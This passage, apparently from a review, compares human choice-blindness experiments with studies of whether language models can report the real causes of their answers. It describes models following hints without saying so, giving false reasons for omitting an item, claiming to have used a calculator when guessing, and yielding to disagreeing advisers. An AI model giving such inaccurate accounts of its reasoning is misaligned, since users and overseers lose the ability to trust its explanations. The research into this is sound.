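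This explanation fits the bread experiment less well. A pattern for an unrelated word should seem at least as unusual as a matching one, yet the matching pattern was the one that made the model *less* likely to report a problem. But Singh and colleagues also argue that real self-monitoring requires a model to represent facts about its own states. A simple check of whether "bread" fits the earlier activations would produce Lindsey's result without any such representation. His experiment is therefore good evidence that earlier activations can influence a later report, but much weaker evidence that the model represents its own intentions.

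*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found a similar influence in the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The researchers planted a concept during the first exchange and removed it before asking about it, so the model could rely only on stored activations. With no background information, the probability of a yes answer was 0.3%. A document explaining how models might access their earlier states raised this to 39.9%, compared with 0.8% when no concept had been planted. In Llama-3.3-70B, however, the same document cut accuracy from 75% to 38%.

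Planting a concept also shifted answers to some unrelated questions that confused the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points. General uncertainty may therefore explain part of the effect. But uncertainty alone doesn't explain how the model could often identify which of nine concepts the researchers had planted.

### Which choices a model makes in advance

Researchers can look for ordinary commitments with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a model's decision from its activations. They often score the probe by the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

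Some practical decisions, such as whether to call an external tool, are present in a model's activations very early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict this decision, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. When they pushed the activations towards the opposite decision, the model's behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. Its written reasoning then often justified the new decision. The intervention matters because a probe can find information that the model never uses.

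Other decisions form as the model works. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two ways of deciding whether to intervene in a situation. A model that decided directly had settled on its decision before it gave any explanation. A probe predicted that decision with a score of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for a prediction from the text alone. In a model that reasoned first, the probe did little better than the text-based prediction until near the end of the reasoning, when its score rose to 0.976. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) describes a similar delay when a model has to answer from one of two contradictory documents. In a Qwen model, a probe predicted which document the model would follow almost perfectly while the answer was forming, but much less well at the end of the prompt.

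An early prediction can also be misleading. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tested a probe on a reasoning model just before the model first mentioned an option it would later reject. The probe identified the option about to be mentioned 79% of the time, but the model's final answer only 30% of the time. One of the controls failed, so the paper does not treat this as firm evidence about reasoning models. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) proposes a stricter test based on the model's own probabilities. A model has committed once these probabilities clearly favour its eventual answer, provided they do not switch to another before the answer appears in the text.

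| Kind of choice | Does the model settle it before it answers? |
|---|---|
| A secret pick from a list of similar options | No, unless it writes the choice in private reasoning |
| A topic for an open request | Often, as a tendency that all runs share |
| A preference it repeats in many wordings | Very probably, also as a tendency |
| Whether to call a tool | Often, sometimes before any reasoning |
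| A decision it reasons about first | Often only near the end of the reasoning |
| A close call, such as 62% for Jonas and 38% for Meera | No, because the random draw decides |

When the model gives two names similar probabilities, this also limits what any swap can show. Suppose the software draws "Jonas", and an experimenter changes the word to "Meera" and has the model process the edited transcript from the start. The activations before the name depend only on the earlier text, so they are the same as if the experimenter had inserted "Meera" before any draw. The draw of "Jonas" leaves no trace that the model could use to report whether it ever made that choice. By contrast, a person who barely preferred one photograph still pointed to it, and might remember doing so.

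## Whether a model's stated reasons match the real causes

When random sampling decides between answers that are about equally likely, no reason the model gives can fully explain its choice. But most answers also have causes that the model could mention, such as a word in the prompt. To test whether models mention such causes, researchers have adapted Nisbett and Wilson's approach by introducing influences of their own.

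### Answers that follow a pattern

In the stocking study, shoppers favoured the pair on the right but never gave its position as a reason. Turpin and colleagues reported something similar in language models in 2023, as Barez and colleagues describe. Each prompt began with example questions whose correct answer was always in the same place, such as option B. The model then reasoned through a new question. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option that fitted the pattern, but never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning. When the pattern pointed to a wrong answer, they still wrote a detailed argument for it. Across a set of reasoning tasks, biased prompts lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

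The stocking study differs from this one in two ways. Nearly all the shoppers denied the influence when asked about it, but Turpin and colleagues looked only at what the models wrote without being asked about the influence, and a model might leave out an influence that it would acknowledge if asked. The pattern of answers was also useful information, unlike the position of the stockings, which has nothing to do with their quality. Someone taking a test in which every answer so far has been B might sensibly guess B again.

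*ABCD* (2026) sorts newer models into three types by how they treat patterns in example answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS uses the pattern openly in its reasoning, Qwen3-8B follows it without mention of it, and Gemma-3-27B makes little use of it.

### How often models acknowledge a hint

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering. They asked factual multiple-choice questions with and without a cue that pointed to one option, and kept the cases where the cue appeared to change the answer. Another language model then judged whether the written reasoning identified the cue as an influence on the answer, and did not count reasoning that only repeated the cue.

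| Cue | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini reasoning model | Qwen reasoning model | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 59% | 68% | 47% | 13% |
| A long argument for one option | 34% | 47% | 16% | 2% |
| A black square that marked the correct option in earlier examples | 25% | 35% | 17% | 3% |
| An answer placed in the model's own turn | 6% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

Some of the switched answers may have had nothing to do with the cue. The cues usually altered 10% to 30% of answers, but random variation and small changes in wording altered about 1% to 5% anyway. Where a cue altered only 10%, up to half of those switches might have happened without it, and a model that did not give the cue as a reason for them would have been right. Similarly, some of the students who named Tide and said that their mothers used it might have named it anyway.

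A model could also score well by claiming that every cue had influenced it. Chua and Evans therefore used a second measure that penalises false claims of influence, and the reasoning models still did better.

Chua and Evans suggest that training explains part of the difference between DeepSeek-R1 and ordinary models. Developers often train ordinary models with a reward model, which rates the whole response, including any reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1's training mainly rewarded correct final answers. When Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as a stand-in for a reward model, it gave higher ratings to responses that hid the cue's influence. This evidence is indirect because they had no access to the reward models that companies use.

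*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) followed up a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested 12 downloadable reasoning models on 498 questions, each with six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers to the suggested option. According to a judge model, the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

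How often models acknowledge what influenced them varies across models and tests. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost double its score in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader standard, and the online service may have supplied an updated version of the model. Most of the leading models in *Did the Model Use That?* scored far lower on users' suggestions.

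The results depend on the scoring method, even when the hints and responses are the same. Young's second method first searched the reasoning for telltale phrases, such as a mention of the professor, and used other judge models only when it found none.

| What the hint claimed | Answers it changed | Judge: reasoning relied on the hint | Phrase search, then judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model had picked this option before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
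| A Stanford professor favoured it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question listed it as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone had got it from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Models nearly always mentioned the professor, but much less often presented the professor's opinion as the reason for their answer. Readers could therefore tell that the model had detected the hint, but not always that it had followed it.

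The claim about an earlier answer is a misattribution, like the one Wu used, and models rarely went along with it. When they did, they were less likely to acknowledge it than any other hint in the table. Chua and Evans also found very low rates of acknowledgment when they placed an answer in the model's own turn. Young suggests that admitting to deference may conflict with training to reason independently. Models may also leave out the earlier answer because "I said so before" is a poor reason for believing something, and give a better one instead, as people do when they defend the wrong photograph.

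Young's sixth hint is the closest to the stocking study because it moved the suggested option to the top of the list. It changed only 186 of 5,976 answers, or about 3%, so it provides little evidence about whether models can report the effects of order. Roy and colleagues' résumé comparisons would be better for testing this, because order had a much larger effect there.

A rough keyword search found that models mentioned the hint they were given in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and none of its answers. Young describes this as suppression, but a short answer to a multiple-choice question has little room for reasons. The gap matters most when users see only the final answer.

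### Reasons that models can read but do not give

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, the study in which a planted thought made a model leave Einstein out of its answer, researchers asked models directly about an influence on their answers. Each planted thought told the model to omit one item from a list and gave either a mild reason, like the one about pseudoscience, or a hateful one, such as "I hate human." The table shows how often the models gave the planted reason as their own.

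| Model | Mild reason | Hateful reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

In one reply, the model admitted that a "private" section hidden from the user contained an instruction to avoid Einstein, so that model could evidently still read the planted thought. If the models could read the hateful thoughts as easily as the mild ones, lack of access cannot explain why they disclosed the hateful ones less often. P.S. could not have mentioned the snow scene aloud, but these models could have copied the reason from their own text. The models are more like the participants in Grassi and colleagues' experiment who noticed that the picture was wrong and still made up a reason for choosing it.

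In Qwen3-8B, activations during the false explanations partly matched patterns linked to sycophancy (a correlation of up to 0.56) and dishonesty (0.41). But a polite, truthful reply to "Why didn't you mention Einstein?" might produce a similar match, so the comparison does not establish that the models meant to mislead anyone.

The 35.3% figure for DeepSeek-R1 may also be too low. After a mild planted reason, about 44% of its lists still included the item. The researchers seem to have asked their question after every list, even when the model had left nothing out and so had no omission to explain.

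### How a model adds 36 and 59

A hint is a cause that researchers supply. To find out how a model reaches an answer without one, they have to examine its activations. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic did this with circuit tracing, which picks out patterns of activation that stand for recognisable ideas and follows how they affect one another. Barez and colleagues discuss one of the examples, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model used two processes at the same time:

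- One estimated the size of the answer. It combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 and arrived at a sum near 92.
- The other found the last digit. It combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and arrived at a sum ending in 5.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate sum while another computed the last digit, and the model combined the results to get 95. When the researchers asked how it got this answer, the model said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. Schools teach this method, and the model learned to describe it from the many texts that explain it. But the model learned to add through training that adjusted its parameters to improve its predictions, and nothing in that training required its description to match the method it used.

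P.S. explained the shovel in a similar way, giving an account that fitted the visible facts and that an outsider would also have given. The model's account was partly right, however, because one of its processes did use the 6 and the 9 to find the last digit. Only the carried 1 has no support in the activations. Unlike P.S.'s speaking hemisphere, the network could still use the activations from both processes while it explained the answer.

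The model may also have answered a slightly different question, because "How did you get that?" can be a request to show how the sum works. The schoolbook method is a good answer to that request. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts, and may introduce artefacts. It could therefore have missed a carrying step, although the two processes it found are enough to produce 95.

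Circuit tracing has also found written reasoning that matched the computation. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model did work from the square root of 64. Another problem required the cosine of a large number, which the model couldn't calculate, so it guessed and wrote that it had used a calculator. When the user suggested that the final answer to such a problem was 4, the model worked backwards and wrote an intermediate value of 0.8 because that led to 4. Without the tracing, all three responses would have looked like worked solutions.

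### Reporting weights that nobody stated

The schoolbook method gave the model a ready-made explanation for the sum. Plunkett and colleagues tested causes that have no such explanation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini (trained the finished models further) on 5,000 choices by 100 imaginary characters. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. Each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The training examples showed what each character chose but never stated the weights.

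The researchers then gave the models new choices and used their answers to work out which weights they had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to report only how much each attribute mattered. The table gives the correlations between the reported weights and those worked out from the models' choices.

| Whose weights, and who reported them | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
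|---|---|---|
| Trained-in weights, reported by the original model before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained-in weights, reported by the fine-tuned model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights for new characters, reported before training in self-report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training in self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

As in Atkinson and colleagues' experiment, the random weights and separate conversations rule out most kinds of guessing. The fine-tuned models probably weren't guessing from old preferences they had kept, either. If they were, the original models' reports should have been almost as accurate, but those reports were close to useless.

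To train the models in self-report, the researchers showed them the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves, so the models could not succeed by memorising the weights they had seen. After training, GPT-4o's reported weights accounted for about 55% of the variation in the correct weights (the square of the correlation between them), up from about 29%.

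The results for new characters are harder to interpret. For these characters, the models relied on their existing preferences, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would like. Common sense could shape both the models' choices and their reports about those choices, just as it could shape an outsider's guesses.

Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected. Training a model to choose small flats for Macbeth may also have taught it to say that Macbeth likes small flats, without the model inspecting how it chooses. Atkinson and colleagues found that choices and accurate reports relied on overlapping internal components, which makes it less likely that the model learned to choose and to report entirely separately. The overlap does not show that the model monitored any particular choice. The reports may come from what Singh and colleagues call stored self-knowledge.

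Stored knowledge would still help the employer who wants to know how much a model generally values database experience, but it would not show why the model picked Jonas this time. Résumé order also differs in kind from the influences in this experiment, which were all features of the options that a buyer might care about.

### Other models as observers

In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as the second character of their response to a given prompt. Each model predicted its own responses better than other models trained on the same facts about it did.

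This is evidence of a self-advantage, but Plunkett and colleagues point out that it may be narrow. A model could work out its response internally and then pick out the second character, much as someone might imagine hearing a joke to find out whether they would laugh. This would let the model predict that it would pick Jonas, but would not help it identify résumé order as the cause.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise a different objection, that one model may predict another badly because the two learned from different data or in different ways. For a fair comparison, the observer should be as similar as possible to the model it observes, so they tested 21 downloadable models, including some that differed only in the random numbers from which their training began.

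One of their experiments used pairs of sentences such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". For each pair, they measured how strongly a model preferred the first sentence by comparing the probabilities it gave them:

D = ln P(first sentence) − ln P(second sentence)

If the first sentence is 20 times as probable as the second, D is about 3. The researchers also asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured each answer. If models introspect, a model's answers should match its own values of D more closely than they match a near-identical model's values.

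A model's answers about grammar matched another model's probabilities more closely when the two models were more alike, but a model had no advantage in predicting its own probabilities beyond that similarity. Another experiment, on which word should come next, gave the same result. Even within one model, answers and probabilities agreed only weakly (about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), although both were usually right about the grammar.

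The comparison is fair, but the question "Which sentence is better English?" is mainly about English, and a model can answer it from what it has read about grammar without consulting its own probabilities. Song and colleagues chose the question because linguists ask people the same thing and treat the answers as a guide to what they know. The result is good evidence against treating language models' answers that way, but weaker evidence against self-knowledge in models asked, or trained, to report on themselves.

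Singh and colleagues used a much simpler observer to re-examine a 2025 experiment by Ji-An and colleagues. In that experiment, a model read short descriptions of actions, such as telling a crying baby that she is loved. Ji-An's team sorted the descriptions into two groups according to the model's activations, showed the model some labeled examples, and asked it to label new ones. The model did better than chance, which looked like awareness of its activations.

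Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numbers that represent the words before the network processes them. When the groups came from the main pattern of variation in the activations, the classifier predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. In another version, the groups reflected whether an action was wrong, which anyone could judge from the descriptions. When the researchers used random labels to define the groups, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common group.

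A 2026 experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues showed a similar shortcut. The prompt contradicted something the model knew, for example by giving Rome as the capital of France. The researchers measured how strongly the model's activations supported each answer and asked the model to predict those measurements. Gemma-3-27B was right 48% of the time about the true answer and 42% about the false one. A classifier given only two words, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 57% and 50%.

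A classifier's success does not prove that the model used the same shortcut. Likewise, an outsider's correct guess about Leila and the flats could not show whether she had guessed or known. The random groups are a better test because ordinary inference no longer helps. But they correspond to an arbitrary pattern in the activations, and few people would expect a person to report an arbitrary pattern in their neurons. Although the model failed on these groups, it might still be able to report something meaningful, such as how much weight it gives to experience.

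### Which reports depend on the cause

Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped to cause the report. Gemini's account of how it wrote a poem doesn't meet this standard, even though it correctly named the poem's rhyme scheme. Its report that its temperature setting was low does. But when asked the same question at a high temperature, the model denied having a temperature setting. A single correct report is therefore weak evidence of a causal link. Showing that the report changes with the cause requires repeated tests at different settings.

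The same distinction is useful for hints, although they are in the prompt rather than inside the model and the criterion was not designed for them. A model can mention a hint that affected its answer just because it can read the hint in the prompt. An outsider who saw a professor's opinion in the prompt and a matching answer from the model might well guess that the opinion had mattered. Acknowledging a hint makes the explanation more accurate, but it does not show that the model detected the hint's effect on itself.

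| Report | Is it accurate? | Did the cause shape the report? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that leaves out the pattern in the example answers | No, it omits an important cause | No sign of it |
| Reasoning that credits a professor's opinion | Usually | Possibly, but the model could also infer it from the prompt |
| A false reason for leaving Einstein out | No | No, although the true reason was in the transcript |
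| "I carried the 1" | Partly | No sign of it for the carrying |
| Weights learned from example choices | Moderately, and more so after training | Yes, in that the same training produced the choices and the reports |
| A prediction of the model's own response | More accurate than other models' predictions | Probably, perhaps by working out the response internally |
| An answer about which sentence is better English | Usually right about English | No sign that the model's own probabilities played a special part |

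The best-supported reports in the table concern what a model tends to prefer or how it would respond. Explanations of a particular answer are less well supported, especially when a familiar explanation is available, as with the schoolbook method. "Jonas has more database experience" is an explanation of this kind. It may reflect a real tendency to value database experience, but it cannot explain why the model preferred Jonas, since both candidates had the same amount. The employer found the cause by reversing the résumés, and these experiments give no reason to think that asking the model again would have worked as well.

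## Whether defending a choice changes later choices

Giving a reason for a choice may affect later choices, even if that reason played no part in the original one. All three views predict some effect, but they differ on how long it should last and whether a strong original preference should limit it.

### From faces to political opinions

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier experiments with faces. Johansson and colleagues reported in 2014 that swaps influenced people's later ratings of the faces and their later choices. Taya and colleagues found a similar change soon after the swap, but no sign of it a week later.

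Hall and colleagues studied political attitudes in 2013, close to a real election. According to Strandberg, they secretly altered people's answers to a political survey and gave them false feedback about which political camp their score matched. Participants accepted more than half of the altered answers as their own, and the researchers reported shifts in voting intentions as well as attitudes. But they revealed the deception soon afterwards, so the study could not show whether any change lasted.

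Strandberg and colleagues tested this in two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants at Lund University. Each participant used a tablet to rate 12 political statements on a scale from 0 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree). One statement said the state should take over Sweden's elementary schools from local municipalities. An experimenter then went through four of the ratings with the participant, but the tablet had moved two of them to the opposite side of the scale.

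One group only had to read each statement aloud and say what their rating meant. The other group also had to explain why they held that opinion. Participants in both groups could press a button to change a rating. They rated the same statements on paper a few minutes later and again after about a week. The researchers told them about the swaps only after that last rating.

Participants corrected about half of the swaps. When they accepted one, their opinion usually shifted in the same direction. In the first experiment, 73% of the new ratings after an accepted swap were on the opposite side of the scale from the original, compared with 11% when there had been no swap. A week later, the figures were 41% and 12%. The second experiment gave similar results.

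People who accepted a swap had been less confident in their opinions, so those opinions might have shifted more anyway. Comparing all the moved ratings with all the others avoids this problem, because the software chose at random which ratings to move. Even with the corrected swaps included, opinions whose ratings had been moved shifted by 12 to 13 points more than the others after a few minutes, and by about 5 to 7 points more after a week.

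### Arguing for the false opinion

People who had to explain the false rating changed their opinions more. Strandberg and colleagues combined both experiments in one statistical model. The table shows the average shifts implied by the model's estimates, in points towards the false rating.

| What the participant did | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the swap without explaining it | 19.6 | 10.5 |
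| Accepted the swap and explained it | 30.3 | 20.2 |
| Corrected the swap, with no request to explain | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Corrected the swap, after a request to explain | 3.9 | 1.7 |

Among people who accepted the swap, the shift without an explanation fell by almost half over the week. The extra shift that came with an explanation, about 10 points (95% interval about 3 to 16), hardly faded.

The comparison is also not fully randomized, because people who had to explain their ratings corrected more of the swaps. Those who still accepted one may have been the easiest to influence. When Strandberg and colleagues compared all swaps in the two groups, including the corrected ones, they found no statistically significant difference.

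A rough calculation suggests this selection cannot explain the result. People accepted about 55% of the swaps when they did not have to explain them and about 45% when they did. Suppose explaining led more people to correct the swap but had no effect on opinions. To produce the averages in the table, those extra people would otherwise have had to move nearly 30 points *away* from the false rating, which is very unlikely.

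In the second experiment, participants spent an average of 93 seconds on their explanations. People who accepted a swap did not shift more if they talked for longer, but among people who corrected the swap, those who took longer moved further towards the false opinion. The researchers noticed informally that these participants often began to argue for the false opinion before correcting it. Starting to defend an opinion may therefore shift people towards it even if they stop, although those who took longer may instead have been less sure of their original opinion.

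### Inferring an opinion from one's own answer

Strandberg and colleagues explain the shifts with self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in the 1960s. According to this theory, people often infer their own opinions from what they have said and done, much as they would infer someone else's. Participants who believe they agreed with a statement infer that they do agree with it, and explaining why gives them further evidence.

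The researchers suggest that participants combine two conflicting records of their opinion, a memory of the original rating and the false rating on the tablet. In simple form:

new rating = w × original rating + (1 − w) × false rating

Here w is the weight of the original memory. If someone's original rating was 75, the tablet showed 25, and the memory and the tablet had equal weight, the new rating would be 50. Strandberg and colleagues say the shifts a few minutes after the swap are consistent with roughly equal weights. They do not consider this irrational, since a record of someone's survey answers is normally good evidence of that person's views.

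Cognitive dissonance is a rival explanation, in which people change their attitudes to reduce the discomfort of acting against their beliefs. *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect* describes self-perception as the better account when attitudes are vague, and dissonance as better when actions clearly contradict beliefs. Self-perception seems to fit choice blindness better, because someone who misses the swap sees no contradiction.

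Self-perception may not explain the whole effect of arguing. In 1954, Irving Janis and Bert King had people argue for estimates about the future, such as how many cinemas would still be open in three years. The speakers moved towards these estimates more than people who did not argue for them, even though they knew they were playing a role. Strandberg and colleagues' participants may likewise have persuaded themselves with their own arguments, or felt committed to an opinion after defending it to the experimenter. The shift among participants who only acknowledged the false rating is better evidence of self-perception, because they gave no arguments.

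### Models that can see their first answer

Language models are also less likely to change an answer when they can see that they gave it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran and colleagues asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. A second message let the model change its answer, with either the first answer or "xx" in its place in the transcript.

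The second message also described an adviser, another model that had supposedly answered the same question. The adviser agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or had its own answer hidden, and the message gave its accuracy as between 50% and 100%. The researchers calculated the original model's confidence in its first answer from the probabilities it gave the two options. Hiding the model's own first answer from it allows a comparison that is impossible with people, because they remember what they said.

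| Model | Fewer changes of mind when the first answer was visible | Rise in confidence from seeing the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 percentage points (32.5% to 13.1%) | 21 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 percentage points | 18 to 20 points |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 percentage points | 14 points |
| o1-preview | 24.5 percentage points (42.6% to 18.1%) | Not measured |

These figures average over all three kinds of advice. When the adviser's answer was hidden, GPT-4o changed its own answer in 35.2% of trials if its own answer was also hidden, but in only 0.7% if it was visible. Seeing its own answer gave the model no new information about the city, so the rise in confidence is a choice-supportive bias. Similarly, in a 2007 experiment, human participants first chose between two broad directions for a field of moving dots, and this choice biased their later estimates of the exact direction.

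The models did more than copy the visible answer. Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B which of two numbers was even, a question with an obvious answer, and in effect swapped its answer by showing it the wrong one as its own. The model abandoned the wrong answer in 74.5% of trials, but abandoned its real answer in only 8.8%.

The bias largely disappeared when the researchers said that the first answer came from another model. Gemma 3 12B then changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. But the new message also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which may have made its answer seem less trustworthy. This could partly explain why *Position Matters More Than Channel* found that the answer's apparent source made little difference. Kumaran and colleagues reported only changes of mind for this test, so their results don't show whether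 the rise in confidence disappeared too.

The models' attachment to their answers was often weak in the face of disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

When Gemma 3 12B couldn't see its first answer, its confidence fell on average about 2.6 times as far as it should have. In this example, a drop that large would take its confidence to about 37%, low enough to change the answer. When an adviser disagreed, Gemma 3 12B gave in 85.0% of the time with its first answer hidden and 39.2% of the time with it visible. GPT-4o's rate fell only from 87.9% to 83.8%.

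### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

The models in that experiment answered with only a letter, so they resemble the participants who acknowledged a rating without defending it. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o changed its attitude after arguing for a position at length. They adapted a standard cognitive dissonance experiment in which people write an essay against their own view and then often move towards the essay's position. People usually shift more if they believe they chose to write the essay, and may not shift at all if someone ordered them to.

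GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or an unrelated essay about the normal distribution. It then rated Putin on four questions, such as how good a leader he was. The researchers told it to ignore the essay and answer from its broad knowledge. In a first study with 150 conversations, its ratings moved strongly toward the position it had argued.

A second study had 900 conversations. In half, the researchers ordered the model to write a particular essay. In the other half, they told it that it was free to choose which side to argue, but that one side would be more useful to them. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations, with higher numbers more favourable to Putin.

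| Essay | Ordered to write it | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Unrelated | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the two Putin essays was 1.76 standard deviations when GPT-4o had no choice and 2.32 when it had one. About three-quarters of the effect was therefore present without a choice, unlike the usual result in people. Lehr and colleagues accept that some of the shift may come from a model's tendency to continue in the tone of earlier text, but argue that this tendency would not depend on choice. They also checked whether GPT-4o had written better essays when offered a choice, and found that differences in quality did not explain the result. They conclude that GPT-4o has a functional analogue of a human self.

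This conclusion goes too far, because the offer of a choice is also part of the transcript. In the text that models learn from, people who agree to write praise of someone probably tend to like that person more than people who are ordered to write it. A model could therefore predict a more favourable rating after an apparently free choice without any sense of having chosen. Lehr and colleagues also describe the effects as far larger than those in human studies, but this comparison is misleading because they measured the effects against the variation between runs of a single model, which is probably smaller than the variation between people.

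In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (2025), Cummins, Elson and Hussey repeated the first study three times. In some conversations GPT-4o wrote the essay, and in others the user supplied it. The model's ratings moved toward the essay's position in both cases, including when the researchers put the whole exchange into a single message. Cummins and colleagues conclude that the model responds to the text in its context, whoever wrote it, and that the original results can be explained without an analogue of a self.

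Their results are good evidence against treating the basic shift as a form of dissonance. But they did not repeat the second study, so they did not test the effect of choice. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say they had described the model as mimicking dissonance, not as sentient, and present new data that they believe invalidate the criticism. A useful next test would be to offer the model a choice and then have the user supply the essay. If the choice still increased the shift, the effect would not depend on the model writing the essay itself.

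### How long the change lasts

People's political opinions were still different a week after a conversation of a few minutes. But a model's parameters do not change during a conversation, so defending a choice stops affecting the model once the defence is no longer in the transcript. If the employer gets the model to defend Meera and then opens a new conversation with the résumés in their original order, the model will be exactly as likely to pick Jonas as it was before it defended her.

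The effect can last longer if a service saves notes from one conversation and adds them to the next, or if developers train the model on its earlier answers. The models in Plunkett and colleagues' study learned lasting preferences from example choices, so training on many defences of Meera might well make a model favour candidates like her. None of the experiments on defended choices tested this.

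The surface view is therefore right about how long the effect lasts in a model, but this follows from how models work and needed no experiment. The essay results also support the surface view, since GPT-4o's ratings shifted even when the user had written the essay. Gemma 3 12B's stronger tendency to keep its own answers is closer to what the storytelling view would predict, but a label in the transcript might be enough to produce it.

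In people, the results fit the storytelling view best. Participants treated a false record as part of their own history and changed their opinions to match. The change was larger when they had argued for the position in the record. People can carry that record into later decisions by remembering the exchange, but a model needs the text in its context.

The partial-access view predicts that a strong original preference should limit the change. Strandberg and colleagues found that confident participants corrected more swaps, but among accepted swaps, confidence did not predict how far opinions moved. The models Kumaran and colleagues tested changed their answers less often when their initial confidence was high, even when their first answer was hidden. This looks like a lasting trace of the original choice, but the models may just have answered the question again.
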